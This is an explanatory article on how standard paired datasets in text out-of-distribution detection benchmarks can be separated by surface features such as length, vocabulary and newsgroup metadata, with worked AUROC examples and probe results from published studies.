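# Surface shortcuts in text out-of-distribution benchmarks: how paired datasets can be told apart by length, vocabulary and formatting

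## What do text out-of-distribution benchmarks measure, and what counts as a shortcut?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ from the data a machine-learning system was trained on. For text, the system is usually a classifier or a language model. Data from the same source as the training data are called in-distribution (ID). OOD data come from another source or belong to classes missing from the training data. A benchmark needs both kinds, and the easy way to get them is to pair two existing datasets, such as film reviews for the ID side and posts from internet newsgroups for the OOD side. This is called a cross-dataset pair. A same-source split instead uses a single dataset and holds out some of its classes as the OOD side. In both designs, the detector scores every text, and the benchmark measures how well the scores separate the two sides.

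The drawback of pairing is that two datasets collected by different people for different purposes will differ in many ways besides topic. One may consist of single sentences, the other of long messages. A detector could do very well on such a pair without responding to what the texts mean. Whether this matters depends on what the benchmark is for, and so on why people want to detect unfamiliar text.

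### Why flag unfamiliar text

A classifier must assign every input to one of its classes, so a sentiment classifier for film reviews will label a recipe positive or negative, possibly with high confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, gave a more worrying example, a medical diagnosis model that confidently classifies a difficult case it should hand to a human. With a working detector, a system can do something other than classify the input. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, list abstaining, asking for human feedback and gathering more information. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, mention a conservative fallback policy.

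Models that generate text have a similar problem. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a news summariser that receives a cooking recipe. With a detector, the system could tell the user that it can't summarise the text. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, used OOD scores to let summarisation and translation models withhold low-quality output. According to Hofmann and colleagues, Ren and colleagues observed that a summariser trained on BBC articles returned "All images are copyrighted" when it received articles from CNN.

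Larger models still need out-of-distribution detection. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) notes that even extremely large models are still limited by their training data and can be confidently wrong on rare cases. *PhantomBench* (2026), a test of how language models handle concepts that do not exist, cites findings that models across sizes and families still fail to abstain on unanswerable inputs.

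Unfamiliar input is only one reason to abstain. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines abstention as refusing to answer a query, and lists reasons including ambiguous questions, low confidence in the answer and harmful requests. A system can also answer unfamiliar text correctly. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) therefore distinguishes OOD detection, where the system declines every OOD text, from selective prediction, where it answers as many texts as it can, ID or OOD, while keeping its accuracy high. In one experiment by Arora and colleagues, a classifier fine-tuned on SST-2, a set of short film-review snippets, correctly labelled 93.8% of SST-2 test items and 94.4% of Yelp business reviews. A perfect OOD detector would have rejected all of the Yelp reviews, including those the classifier labelled correctly.

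### From a score to a decision

Most detectors compute a score for the text and compare it with a threshold. If a higher score means more anomalous, texts above the threshold count as OOD. Many papers flip the sign, which makes no substantive difference. Operators commonly set the threshold on held-out ID text so that 95% of it is classified as ID.

Maximum softmax probability (MSP) needs a classifier. The softmax is the final step that turns a classifier's raw outputs into probabilities over its classes, and the anomaly score is the largest of these with a minus sign:

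$$s_{\text{MSP}}(x) = -\max_k \, p(y=k \mid x)$$

A review that gets 0.52 for "positive" and 0.48 for "negative" therefore scores as more anomalous than one that gets 0.99 for either.

Perplexity needs a language model, typically one that researchers have fine-tuned on the ID text. It is the exponential of the model's average surprise per token, a token being a word or a piece of one:

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\Big)$$

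Here T is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to a choice among 20 equally likely tokens at each step.

Two further scores use embeddings, the vectors by which a neural network represents texts. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a text's embedding z lies from the mean μ of the ID embeddings. It discounts directions in which the ID embeddings themselves vary a great deal, by way of their covariance matrix Σ:

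$$d^2(z) = (z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)$$

Where the ID data have labelled classes, detectors usually take the distance to the nearest class mean. The nearest-neighbour score is the distance to the k-th closest ID embedding, ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖, so it doesn't assume that the ID embeddings cluster around a mean. Hofmann and colleagues still compare their 2026 method with Mahalanobis distance, nearest neighbours and perplexity.

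None of these scores directly measures whether a text came from another distribution. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) makes this its main criticism of the scores that rely on classifiers. Low confidence means that the classifier does not strongly favour any label, and a large distance means that the features are unusual. An ambiguous ID text can produce low confidence, and an OOD text can produce high confidence and a small distance. The paper's evidence comes from images. A network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks represented dogs so much like cats that the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs barely better than chance.

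Hofmann and colleagues define a text as OOD if its probability under the ID distribution falls below some small value. Nobody can compute that probability for real text, so benchmarks label each text by the dataset it came from. A high result therefore shows only that a score is associated with the source dataset.

### AUROC, and two error rates with almost the same name

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a random OOD text scores as more anomalous than a random ID text. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and a value below 0.5 means the detector tends to score ID texts as more anomalous than OOD texts. Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that the value is the same whichever class one calls positive.

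A detector can reach a high AUROC by counting words alone. In an invented example, four ID texts have 8, 12, 19 and 30 words, and four OOD texts have 25, 120, 289 and 400, which makes 16 pairs of one ID and one OOD text. The detector ranks a pair correctly when the OOD text is longer. The three longest OOD texts are longer than every ID text, which gives 12 correct pairs. The 25-word text is longer than three of the ID texts, which gives 3 more. The AUROC is the share of pairs ranked correctly, 15 out of 16, or 0.94.

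This rule assumes that the OOD texts are longer than the ID texts. Scoring each text by its distance from the average ID length, 17.25 words, requires only the ID lengths and still ranks 14 pairs correctly, an AUROC of 0.88. A trivial score like this, fitted without any OOD examples, is called an ID-only baseline.

Arora and colleagues found a real case close to the invented example when they tried scoring texts by total log-probability, which is the sum used in perplexity without the division by T. Every token adds a negative term (or at best zero), so long texts tend to have lower totals than short ones. The ID set was IMDB, whose reviews run to a full paragraph, and the OOD set was SST-2, which has one or two sentences per item. The AUROC was near 0 because the score almost always ranked the long ID reviews as more anomalous than the short OOD texts. The researchers suspect that length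 was the cause. Perplexity, which averages over tokens, reached 0.969 on the same pair. If the long texts had been in the OOD set, the total log-probability's dependence on length would have raised its AUROC.

Papers use similar names for two different error rates at a fixed threshold. Hendrycks and colleagues and Arora and colleagues set the threshold so that it catches 95% of the OOD texts, and report the share of ID texts wrongly flagged as OOD. They call this FAR95, the false alarm rate at 95% recall. The convention goes back at least to *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018), which also treats OOD as the positive class but calls the measure FPR95. Uppaal and colleagues use the name FPR95 too, but they set the threshold so that it keeps 95% of the ID texts, and report the share of OOD texts that the detector accepts as ID.

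Lower is better in both cases, but the numbers are not interchangeable. If the 25-word OOD text in the example were shortened to 10 words, the detector would have to flag every text of 10 words or more to catch the OOD texts (with only four, 95% means all of them). It would then also flag three of the four ID texts, a false alarm rate of 75%. To keep all four ID texts, it would have to accept every text of up to 30 words, including one of the four OOD texts, a rate of 25%. An operator can set the threshold for 95% ID recall using ID text alone, but setting it for 95% OOD recall requires a sample of OOD texts that the system has not yet encountered.

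### Background shift and semantic shift

Arora and colleagues divide the features of a text into semantic features, which depend on the label, and background features, which do not. Their example of background shift is a move from movie reviews on IMDB to book reviews on GoodReads. Words of praise such as "best" and "beautifully" stay about as common, while "book" replaces "movie". Semantic shift occurs when new classes appear, such as when a flight-booking system receives a request for meal vouchers. In a sentiment task, length is a background feature if positive and negative reviews are about equally long.

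The division also predicts which score will change. By Bayes' rule, a classifier's probability for label y is proportional to p(x | y)p(y). If the background features are independent of the label, they contribute the same factor for every label and cancel out. An ideal classifier's MSP should therefore stay the same under background shift, while perplexity, which depends on every token, should change. On SST-2 against Yelp, where the classifier kept its accuracy, MSP reached an AUROC of only 0.575, while perplexity reached 0.987.

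Real dataset pairs usually mix the two shifts, so Arora and colleagues classify each pair by the more prominent one. They exclude pairs in which the task changes, reasoning that users generally know what a system is for. Uppaal and colleagues classify such pairs as semantic shift. Their ID set for these pairs is 20 Newsgroups, a collection of newsgroup posts sorted by topic, and the OOD sets include sentence pairs for textual entailment and the English side of a translation corpus. These OOD sets differ from 20 Newsgroups in genre and format as well as topic, so a detector that tells them apart may not be responding to topic.

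### When a surface feature is a shortcut

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. In their toy example, a network learns to tell stars from moons by their position, because the training images always show stars in the top right or bottom left. When the shapes move, the network does no better than chance. They concede that what it should have used instead is "in the eye of the beholder", although people tend to agree on shape.

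There is less agreement about what OOD benchmarks should test, so what counts as a shortcut depends on the benchmark's stated aim. A surface feature is a shortcut if it separates the two test sets but is irrelevant to that aim. Length is a shortcut in a benchmark of unseen topics, but it is a valid signal for a filter meant to reject anything unlike a two-line customer query.

Geirhos and colleagues also distinguish the shortcut opportunities in a dataset from the rule a model ends up using. For OOD benchmarks, this distinction, together with the benchmark result, leads to three claims that people often confuse. The first is that surface features can separate the two sets. This is a fact about the data, and a labelled probe, a simple classifier trained on examples of both sets, can establish it. The second is that a particular detector separates them, which its AUROC shows. The third is that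 the detector uses the surface feature to do so. This claim is about mechanism and needs different evidence, which comes from changing the feature, or equalising it across the two sets, and seeing whether the score changes.

A detector can fail on two datasets that are easy to tell apart. Arora and colleagues trained a labelled probe to separate SST-2 from Yelp using bag-of-words features, which record the words a text contains but not their order. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.998, while MSP stays close to chance on the same pair. When a detector does separate two datasets whose texts differ in length, it may be responding to topic rather than length.

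A model can use its whole input even when the dataset contains a shortcut, as research on natural language inference shows. The task is to decide whether a premise supports a hypothesis. Classifiers that see only the hypothesis do far better than chance on some datasets, which led many readers to conclude that full models must be ignoring the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. On SNLI, a standard dataset for the task, their hypothesis-only model reached 70% accuracy and their full model 91%. They then rewrote the premises of 300 SNLI examples so that the correct label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. On the whole, the full model was using the premise. It got 76% to 90% of the rewritten examples right for five of the six kinds of label change, though only 42% when "neutral" became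 "entailment".

Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, automated the idea by replacing part of an input with part of another example, chosen at random, and counting how often the prediction changed. The results across ten datasets and four tasks were less reassuring. Some models relied on partial inputs, how much they did so depended mainly on the dataset, and correlations in the data were a poor guide to when models did this.

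The parallel with OOD detection is loose in one respect, because the two kinds of model are trained differently. Training rewards an inference classifier for using the artefact, since the artefact helps predict the labels. A detector fitted only to ID text sees no OOD examples, so its training doesn't reward using length to tell the two apart. Length can still affect the score through the way it is calculated, as seems to have happened with the total log-probability, or through the embeddings. Measuring how often this happens requires experiments on the detectors themselves.

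## Which dataset pairs are standard, and how do they differ on the surface?

Many text OOD benchmarks use the same few datasets. Researchers collected them to train sentiment classifiers, sort questions or test translation systems, and had no reason to make them alike in length or style. The pairings developed between 2016 and 2021, as each paper kept some of the previous one's choices and changed others.

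### How the pairs took shape

Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a sentiment classifier on IMDB, a set of 50,000 film reviews, and tested whether its confidence fell on reviews from two other collections. Customer Reviews covers consumer products. Movie Review contains snippets by professional film critics, whereas IMDB reviews are full-length and written by amateurs. So from the start, film reviews from another source counted as OOD for a film-review classifier. The paper also used same-source splits, holding out 5 of the 20 topics in 20 Newsgroups and some of the subjects in two collections of Reuters news stories.

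In another experiment, Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a part-of-speech tagger, which labels each word as a noun, verb and so on, on articles from the *Wall Street Journal*. The tagger's confidence separated the articles from tweets fairly well (an AUROC of 0.80) and from blog posts much less well (0.61). They attributed the gap to blogs being closer in style to newswire.

Two years later, Hendrycks and colleagues tested a method called outlier exposure on a much wider range of pairs. The method trains a classifier to give low-confidence predictions on a collection of unrelated texts, in the hope that its confidence will also be low on other unfamiliar texts. The three ID datasets were 20 Newsgroups, TREC (a set of questions) and SST (the Stanford Sentiment Treebank of film reviews). Each was paired with the same ten OOD sets, for a total of 30 pairs. The OOD sets included IMDB, Yelp restaurant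 reviews and five parts of the English Web Treebank, a corpus of online writing. One of those parts consists of newsgroup posts, so newsgroup posts served as OOD text for 20 Newsgroups.

The unrelated texts used in training were single sentences from Wikipedia, and newsgroup posts are usually much longer. A classifier trained on both could therefore meet part of the outlier exposure objective by giving low-confidence predictions for any short text, whereas training on ID text alone doesn't reward using length. The results don't show clearly whether this happened. After outlier exposure, the hardest OOD set to tell from 20 Newsgroups was IMDB, whose reviews are also long. But the next hardest was a set of short sentences from SNLI, the inference dataset, which a detector that relied on length should have separated easily.

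In 2020, Hendrycks and colleagues reduced the design to one ID set and five OOD sets. The ID set was SST-2, the version of SST with only positive and negative classes. The OOD sets were 20 Newsgroups, the English side of two English–German translation datasets (WMT16 and Multi30K), and two inference datasets (RTE and SNLI).

Zhou, Liu and Chen (2021), in *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers*, wrote that the field still had no well-established benchmark, and extended this one. They used four ID datasets: SST-2, IMDB, 20 Newsgroups and TREC-10, a version of TREC with six broad question types. Each is also used as OOD data for the others, unless the two share a task. Four more datasets are used only as OOD data: WMT16, Multi30K, RTE and MNLI, an inference dataset that replaces SNLI. This gives 26 ID/OOD pairs.

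They required that OOD texts belong to none of the ID classes, and checked this by reading the label descriptions and inspecting samples by hand. This requirement is also why no inference dataset appears on the ID side. Inference labels cover every possible relation between two sentences, so it is hard to say what would fall outside them.

The rule restricts only labels, so two datasets can satisfy it however much they differ in length, style or layout. Even to labels it applies loosely, because it compares whole tasks rather than individual texts. A newsgroup post that praises a motorcycle arguably belongs to SST-2's positive class, but the benchmark counts it as OOD because 20 Newsgroups is a topic classification dataset. In practice, a pair qualifies when its two datasets were built for different tasks, and such datasets are especially likely to differ on the surface.

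Later papers reused this design with small changes. *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Chen, Bi and colleagues, 2022) kept the four ID datasets but switched from MNLI back to SNLI. *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) kept SST-2 and 20 Newsgroups as ID sets for its cross-task setting, where the ID and OOD datasets come from different tasks.

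Papers sometimes use the same dataset name for different texts. In 2018, Hendrycks and colleagues used only the hypotheses from SNLI, which are single sentences. In 2020, they joined each premise to its hypothesis. For Multi30K, Zhou and colleagues combined three test sets into 2,532 captions, while Chen and colleagues used 1,014 captions in 2022. The SST-2 training set has 67,349 items in Zhou and colleagues' paper and 6,920 in Chen and colleagues', although the test sets are the same size. The larger version probably counts phrases cut from the reviews as separate items, which would make its training texts shorter on average than its test texts. Two papers' scores for "SST-2 against Multi30K" may therefore be based on rather different data.

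### Length

Chen and colleagues published the average text length for all eight datasets in their 2022 benchmark. Their tables give no unit, but the 2023 paper repeats the figures for SST-2 and IMDB with tokens as the unit.

| Dataset | What each text is | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| TREC-10 | A question, labelled by the type of answer it asks for | 10 |
| Multi30K | An English description of an image | 13 |
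| SST-2 | A short extract from a film review | 19 |
| SNLI | A premise and a hypothesis, joined | 21 |
| WMT16 | An English text from a translation test set | 22 |
| RTE | A premise and a hypothesis, joined | 48 |
| IMDB | A full-length film review | 230 |
| 20 Newsgroups | A message posted to an internet discussion group | 289 |

Six of the datasets have average lengths between 10 and 48, and the other two average above 200. Of the 26 pairs in the 2022 benchmark, 14 pair a short dataset with a long one. These 14 are spread very unevenly across the ID datasets. With 20 Newsgroups as ID, six of the seven OOD sets are short, all except IMDB. With SST-2 as ID, only one of the six OOD sets, 20 Newsgroups, is long. Length could therefore help a detector on far more pairs when the ID texts are newsgroup posts than when they are film-review extracts.

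Length looks useless for telling some of the remaining pairs apart. SST-2 and WMT16 have average lengths of 19 and 22, and SST-2 and SNLI are even closer. If a detector separates those pairs well, it probably relies on something other than length. Other pairs have intermediate length gaps. RTE texts are two and a half times as long as SST-2 texts and nearly five times as long as TREC questions.

These judgements rest on averages, which can overstate or understate how well length separates two datasets. Suppose every ID text has 19 words, while 90% of OOD texts have 19 words and the other 10% have 2,129. The OOD average is then 230, the same as IMDB's, but ranking texts by length gives an AUROC of only 0.55 because most comparisons are ties. If instead half of the OOD texts have 4 words and half have 40, the OOD average is 22, the same as WMT16's, yet distance from the ID average separates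 the two sets perfectly. Real datasets are unlikely to be this extreme, but the AUROC of length depends on the whole distribution of lengths, so it has to be measured for each pair. Chen and colleagues cite the two averages to support their claim that length distinguishes IMDB reviews well from SST-2 reviews. The twelvefold difference makes this very likely, but the averages don't show how many reviews a length rule would misclassify.

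ID and OOD texts can be much closer in length when they come from the same source. In 2022, Chen and colleagues also used CLINC, a set of requests to a dialogue system. The ID requests fall into 150 supported types, and the OOD requests are for things the system cannot do. Their average lengths are 8 and 9, respectively. Chen and colleagues also split a collection of news items by category, with the five most common categories as ID and the other 36 as OOD. The average lengths in that split are 30 and 29.

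A large difference in length does not guarantee a high detection score. Of the five OOD sets that Hendrycks and colleagues paired with SST-2 in 2020, 20 Newsgroups has by far the longest texts. But a sentiment classifier that used only word counts had an AUROC of 0.17 on it, well below chance, because it was more confident about newsgroup posts than about film reviews. This is possibly because such a classifier adds up a weight for every word, so a long text can build up a large total for one class. If so, the difference in length made detection worse.

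### Vocabulary

Vocabulary separates some pairs that length does not. The film reviews in SST-2 and the image descriptions in Multi30K are both short, but reviews tend to mention plots, actors and directors, while captions name the people and objects in a picture. TREC consists entirely of questions, so words such as "who", "what" and "when" should be far more common there than in any other set. The topics of 20 Newsgroups include motorcycles, baseball, cryptography, Middle Eastern politics and computer hardware, so it is hard to find a word that most posts share, but many posts contain words that would be out of place in a film review.

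Some of these differences are legitimate clues, such as the word "motorcycle" in a benchmark of unseen topics. The form of a question is less justified as a clue, because a detector that flags a question about a film for beginning with "who" is responding to its genre rather than its subject.

Vocabulary is also related to length, because longer texts tend to contain more different words. In four of the 20 newsgroups, the 2,034 training posts contain 34,118 different terms, and the average post contains about 159 of them, according to scikit-learn's documentation page *Real world datasets*. The average SST-2 text has 19 tokens, counting repetitions. A classifier that receives word counts can therefore use the number of different words in a text as a signal of its length, even if length is not a separate feature.

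### Headers, signatures and joined sentences

The best-documented formatting problem is in 20 Newsgroups, a collection of messages from an early internet discussion system. The raw files include much text that the writer didn't compose as part of the message: header lines (such as the name of the computer that sent the post), signature blocks, and passages quoted from earlier posts under a line such as "In article … wrote:".

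scikit-learn demonstrates what this does to topic classification. The example uses a naive Bayes classifier, a simple model based on word frequencies, and four groups: atheism, religion, computer graphics and space. The measure is the F-score, which combines precision and recall, averaged over the four groups. With all the metadata in place, the classifier scored 0.882. After the removal of headers, signatures and quotations from the test posts, it scored 0.773. Removing them from the training posts as well gave 0.770, so retraining on clean text did not win back the loss.

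The documentation also lists the clues the classifier used. Some header lines are more common in certain groups, and posters in some groups are more often affiliated with a university. The word "article" indicates how often people in a group quote one another, and some features are the names or e-mail addresses of individual posters from that period. These clues would not help with documents from another period. The documentation therefore recommends removing the metadata before evaluating a text classifier, and describes the resulting lower score as more realistic.

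This experiment is about telling newsgroups apart, so it bears most directly on same-source splits, which can still contain shortcuts. If a benchmark holds out some newsgroups as OOD and keeps the metadata, the two sides will differ in headers and regular posters as well as in topic.

The problem is probably worse for cross-dataset pairs, though the experiment did not test them. A film review or a caption would not normally contain a posting header. In the experiment, "edu", the ending of American university addresses, was among the ten highest-weighted terms in three of the four groups, next to words like "it" and "in". In this kind of classifier, a high weight mostly reflects how common a term is within the group. A term that is nearly as common as "it" in one dataset and almost absent from the other would separate the two regardless of subject matter.

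The effect on published OOD results depends on which copy of the dataset the researchers used. scikit-learn's *Classification of text documents using sparse features* notes that the library's loader keeps the metadata by default, which can make classification "too easy". Hugging Face, which hosts datasets and models, also offers a copy without headers, signatures and quotations. Zhou and colleagues (2021) and Chen and colleagues (2022) don't mention metadata when they describe the dataset. Their copies differed, since the splits total 18,828 posts in one paper and 18,846 in the other.

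The two papers also seem to have divided the posts differently. Zhou and colleagues split them at random, while the sizes that Chen and colleagues report match scikit-learn's split, which puts earlier posts in the training set and later ones in the test set. A random split puts posts by the same people and from the same discussions in both sets. The ID test posts then resemble the training posts more than new posts would, which should make the OOD texts easier to detect.

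Benchmark builders introduce a formatting quirk into the inference datasets by joining each premise and hypothesis into one text. The second statement often repeats words from the first and may contradict it, which is rare in ordinary writing. A detector that flags such a text may be reacting to the join, and might not flag the same sentences separately.

Other traces of collection and cleaning, such as leftover HTML in reviews, all-lowercase text or a space before every full stop, could also distinguish two datasets if only one has them. These traces can differ between releases of the same dataset, and preprocessing can remove them or add new ones, so auditors have to check the exact files that a benchmark uses.

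### Is a long film review out-of-distribution for a short one?

SST-2 and IMDB both consist of film reviews and share the same task and two labels. They differ mainly in length and style, so whether they count as OOD to each other depends almost entirely on whether surface differences count, and researchers disagree about that.

In 2018, Hendrycks and colleagues used IMDB as an OOD set for SST and described the two as having "similar statistics", although their texts differ greatly in length. In 2020, Hendrycks and colleagues left the pair out of their detection tests and used it to measure generalisation, where the classifier should label the unfamiliar reviews correctly. Zhou and colleagues excluded the pair because the two datasets share a task. Chen and colleagues followed them in excluding it from the main benchmark of their 2022 paper, but treated IMDB as OOD for SST-2 in a separate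 test of background shift. In 2023, Chen and colleagues used each dataset as OOD for the other. Hendrycks and colleagues described SST-2 in 2020 as written by experts and IMDB as written by lay reviewers, while Chen and colleagues described them the opposite way in 2022. The 2022 description is probably a slip, since Hendrycks and Gimpel also describe the IMDB reviews as amateur.

According to the 2023 paper, a classifier can still label such texts, but its accuracy tends to drop significantly, so rejecting them is safer when mistakes have serious consequences. The 2020 generalisation results support this only for some models. An older type of network, trained on IMDB, fell from 89.9% accuracy on IMDB to 63.7% on SST-2. RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, lost about three percentage points whichever of the two datasets it was trained on. With a model like RoBERTa, a detector that rejected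 every review from the other dataset would discard many correct answers to avoid a few extra errors.

Zhou and colleagues take the opposite view, that a model can accept texts from another source if they belong to its classes. Their benchmark does not test whether a detector does so. When SST-2 is the ID set, IMDB is left out of both the OOD texts and the texts to be accepted. A detector that rejected everything much longer than an SST-2 extract would reject nearly all IMDB reviews. This is a mistake by the benchmark's own rule, but the detector would lose no points for it and would gain some on 20 Newsgroups.

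## How well can word counts alone tell the paired datasets apart?

The standard pairs differ in length, vocabulary and formatting. A labelled probe, which is a classifier trained on texts labelled by dataset, measures how many individual texts these differences can separate. The idea comes from computer vision. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) traces it to the 2011 "Name That Dataset" experiment, in which Torralba and Efros trained a model to identify which of several datasets each image came from. For text, word counts alone are often enough to identify the source.

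### How the probe works

An auditor pools the ID and OOD test texts and labels each with the dataset it came from. Each text then becomes a list of numbers, one for every word in the vocabulary, giving how often that word occurs. Next, the auditor fits a logistic regression on part of the pool, often 80%. This is a simple classifier that learns one weight per word, plus an offset b. With c_j(x) as the count of word j in text x and w_j as its weight, the probability that the text is OOD is

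$$P(\text{OOD} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-b-\sum_j w_j\,c_j(x)\big)}$$

Suppose a probe that separates film reviews from business reviews has a weight of −2 for "film", 1.5 for "food" and zero for all other words, with an offset of 0.5. A text that mentions "film" once then has a predicted probability of 0.18 of being a business review, and one that mentions "food" twice has a probability of 0.97.

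The auditor scores the remaining texts with these weights and computes the AUROC. The scored texts have to be ones the probe has not seen, because the vocabulary often has more words than the pool has texts. The regression can then fit its training texts almost perfectly by giving weight to words that occur in only one text.

Raw counts also reflect the length of a text. If "the" has a weight of 0.1, a review that uses it forty times gains 4 points in the sum, more than one mention of "food" could add. Dividing the counts by the length of the text removes most of this effect. An auditor testing whether vocabulary separates two datasets should therefore report whether the probe used raw counts or counts divided by length.

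The last step is to look at the words with the largest weights. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) did this for answers from five chatbots. Its logistic regression on single words and pairs of adjacent words identified the right chatbot for 85.5% of answers, compared with 20% for guessing. "Certainly" and "such as" were among the strongest signs of ChatGPT, and "according to" and "based on" among those of Claude. All five chatbots had answered the same prompts, so these phrases reflect style more than subject.

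A list of top words can mislead when many words carry the same information, because the regression spreads the weight among them. *Authorship identification under domain shift* (Wang, 2026), a survey of authorship research, describes a method that avoids this problem. The method, called "unmasking", removes a classifier's strongest features and measures how quickly its performance drops. If performance dropped quickly on a dataset pair, that would mean a handful of words accounted for most of the classifier's ability to tell the two datasets apart.

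The probe learns from labelled OOD texts, so it cannot serve as a detector. Hendrycks and colleagues used the confidence of a word-count sentiment model, trained without labelled OOD texts, as an OOD score.

### Results on the standard pairs

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* has the most extensive set of results for OOD pairs. For each pair, Arora and colleagues trained a bag-of-words logistic regression on 80% of the test data and evaluated it on the other 20%. They called it the "oracle" and presented it as an estimate of the upper bound on detection performance, not as an audit. The table compares its AUROC with those of their two detectors, perplexity from a fine-tuned GPT-2 and MSP from a fine-tuned RoBERTa.

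| ID | OOD | Word-count probe | Perplexity | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | IMDB | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.662 |
| SST-2 | Yelp | 0.998 | 0.987 | 0.575 |
| IMDB | SST-2 | 1.000 | 0.969 | 0.826 |
| IMDB | Yelp | 1.000 | 0.779 | 0.671 |
| Yelp | SST-2 | 0.998 | 0.989 | 0.859 |
| Yelp | IMDB | 1.000 | 0.866 | 0.618 |
| SNLI | RTE | 0.998 | 0.946 | 0.787 |
| SNLI | MNLI | 0.997 | 0.967 | 0.756 |
| RTE | SNLI | 0.997 | 0.812 | 0.451 |
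| RTE | MNLI | 0.970 | 0.814 | 0.555 |
| MNLI | SNLI | 0.997 | 0.757 | 0.561 |
| MNLI | RTE | 0.967 | 0.680 | 0.765 |
| DBPedia, 4 classes | DBPedia, other classes | 0.996 | 0.754 | 0.888 |
| News, 5 classes | News, other classes | 0.720 | 0.602 | 0.789 |
| IMDB | IMDB, minimally edited | 0.775 | 0.535 | 0.637 |

On the six sentiment pairs, the probe wrongly flags at most 1.1% of the ID texts at the threshold that catches 95% of the OOD texts. SST-2 and IMDB both contain film reviews, so subject can't explain much of the result for that pair. Length probably contributes, but the paper doesn't specify whether the counts were adjusted for it. IMDB and Yelp differ in subject, so words such as "movie" and "restaurant" could explain much of the result for that pair. The paper reports scores but not word weights, so the balance between subject and style is unknown for all six pairs.

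Swapping the ID and OOD sets leaves the probe's result almost unchanged, as expected of a measurement of the data. The probe scores 0.997 on SNLI and MNLI in both directions, but perplexity drops from 0.967 to 0.757 when MNLI becomes the ID set. Since the datasets are equally separable in both directions, the drop must come from the detector. MNLI draws on ten genres, and a language model fitted to such varied text may also assign low perplexity to SNLI.

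Arora and colleagues also used five of those genres as separate datasets: fiction, government, telephone, travel and the magazine *Slate*. Across the 20 combinations, the probe scored between 0.927 and 0.994, perplexity between 0.606 and 0.927, and MSP between 0.453 and 0.592. Two sides drawn from one dataset can therefore still be easy to separate by vocabulary. Some of the words that separate travel from fiction must be about travel, and the AUROC does not distinguish their effect from that of style.

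The probe also works on deliberately altered data. One variant of MNLI has "and true is true" added to every hypothesis. These texts can be found largely by counting "true", and the probe scores 0.998. Perplexity scores 0.424, slightly worse than chance. When the phrase appears five times in each premise, the probe scores 1.000 and perplexity falls to 0.196, because language models tend to assign high probability to repetitive text. The probe scores 0.999 on a variant with "and false is not true" added, 0.997 on one that tests numerical reasoning and 0.973 on one built from antonyms. Perplexity is below chance on all three. On HANS, a set of template-written inference examples, the probe scores 1.000 and perplexity 0.983.

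In another variant, one word in each premise is misspelled, and the probe still reaches 0.984. This is puzzling, since most misspellings should be too rare for the probe to learn weights for them. Without the weights, it is hard to tell what the probe relies on.

The altered set that is hardest to tell apart from its original is the minimally edited version of IMDB, where annotators reversed each review's sentiment with as few changes as they could. They edited both positive and negative reviews, so words of praise and blame should stay about equally common overall. An AUROC of 0.775 suggests that some other difference remains, perhaps in the words annotators liked to insert or in the selection of reviews.

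In a related comparison, *Understanding, Detecting, and Separating Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Samples in Text Classification* (2022) measures how similar each test text's weighted word counts are to those of the ID training set, for pairs including IMDB with SST-2. This needs no source labels and is closer to the situation of a real detector, which can compare new text only with ID text.

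### A high score without a shortcut

A high AUROC alone does not prove that a benchmark is flawed, as DBPedia shows. This dataset contains Wikipedia texts sorted into 14 non-overlapping classes, and Arora and colleagues used four as ID and the other ten as OOD. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.996, as high as on many cross-dataset pairs, even though both sides come from the same encyclopedia. The vocabulary changes with the topic. An entry about a plant will mention leaves or species, words that rarely appear in an entry about a company.

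Such words are legitimate clues in a benchmark of unseen topics, but the AUROC of 0.996 could also come from formatting that happens to differ between the classes. The quickest way to check is to look at the words with the largest weights. The separation is at least partly legitimate if they name plants and companies, and probably a shortcut if they are fragments of markup.

### A low score without similar data

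The news split has the opposite problem, because the "oracle" probe scores too low to be an upper bound. Arora and colleagues took the five most frequent categories of a HuffPost news collection as ID and the other 36 as OOD. The probe scored 0.720, while MSP, an ordinary detector that had seen no OOD text, scored 0.789.

The probe and the MSP classifier had different advantages. The probe was trained on OOD examples, but it had only 80% of the test data to learn from. It also treated every word as unrelated to every other, so learning that "senator" indicates one side did not help it with "congressman". The news items are also short, about 30 words or tokens on average in a similar split by Chen and colleagues, so the probe had few words to count. The MSP classifier started from RoBERTa, which had already learned from a huge amount of text which words are used alike. It was then fine-tuned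 on labelled examples of the five ID categories, and those labels help define the ID side.

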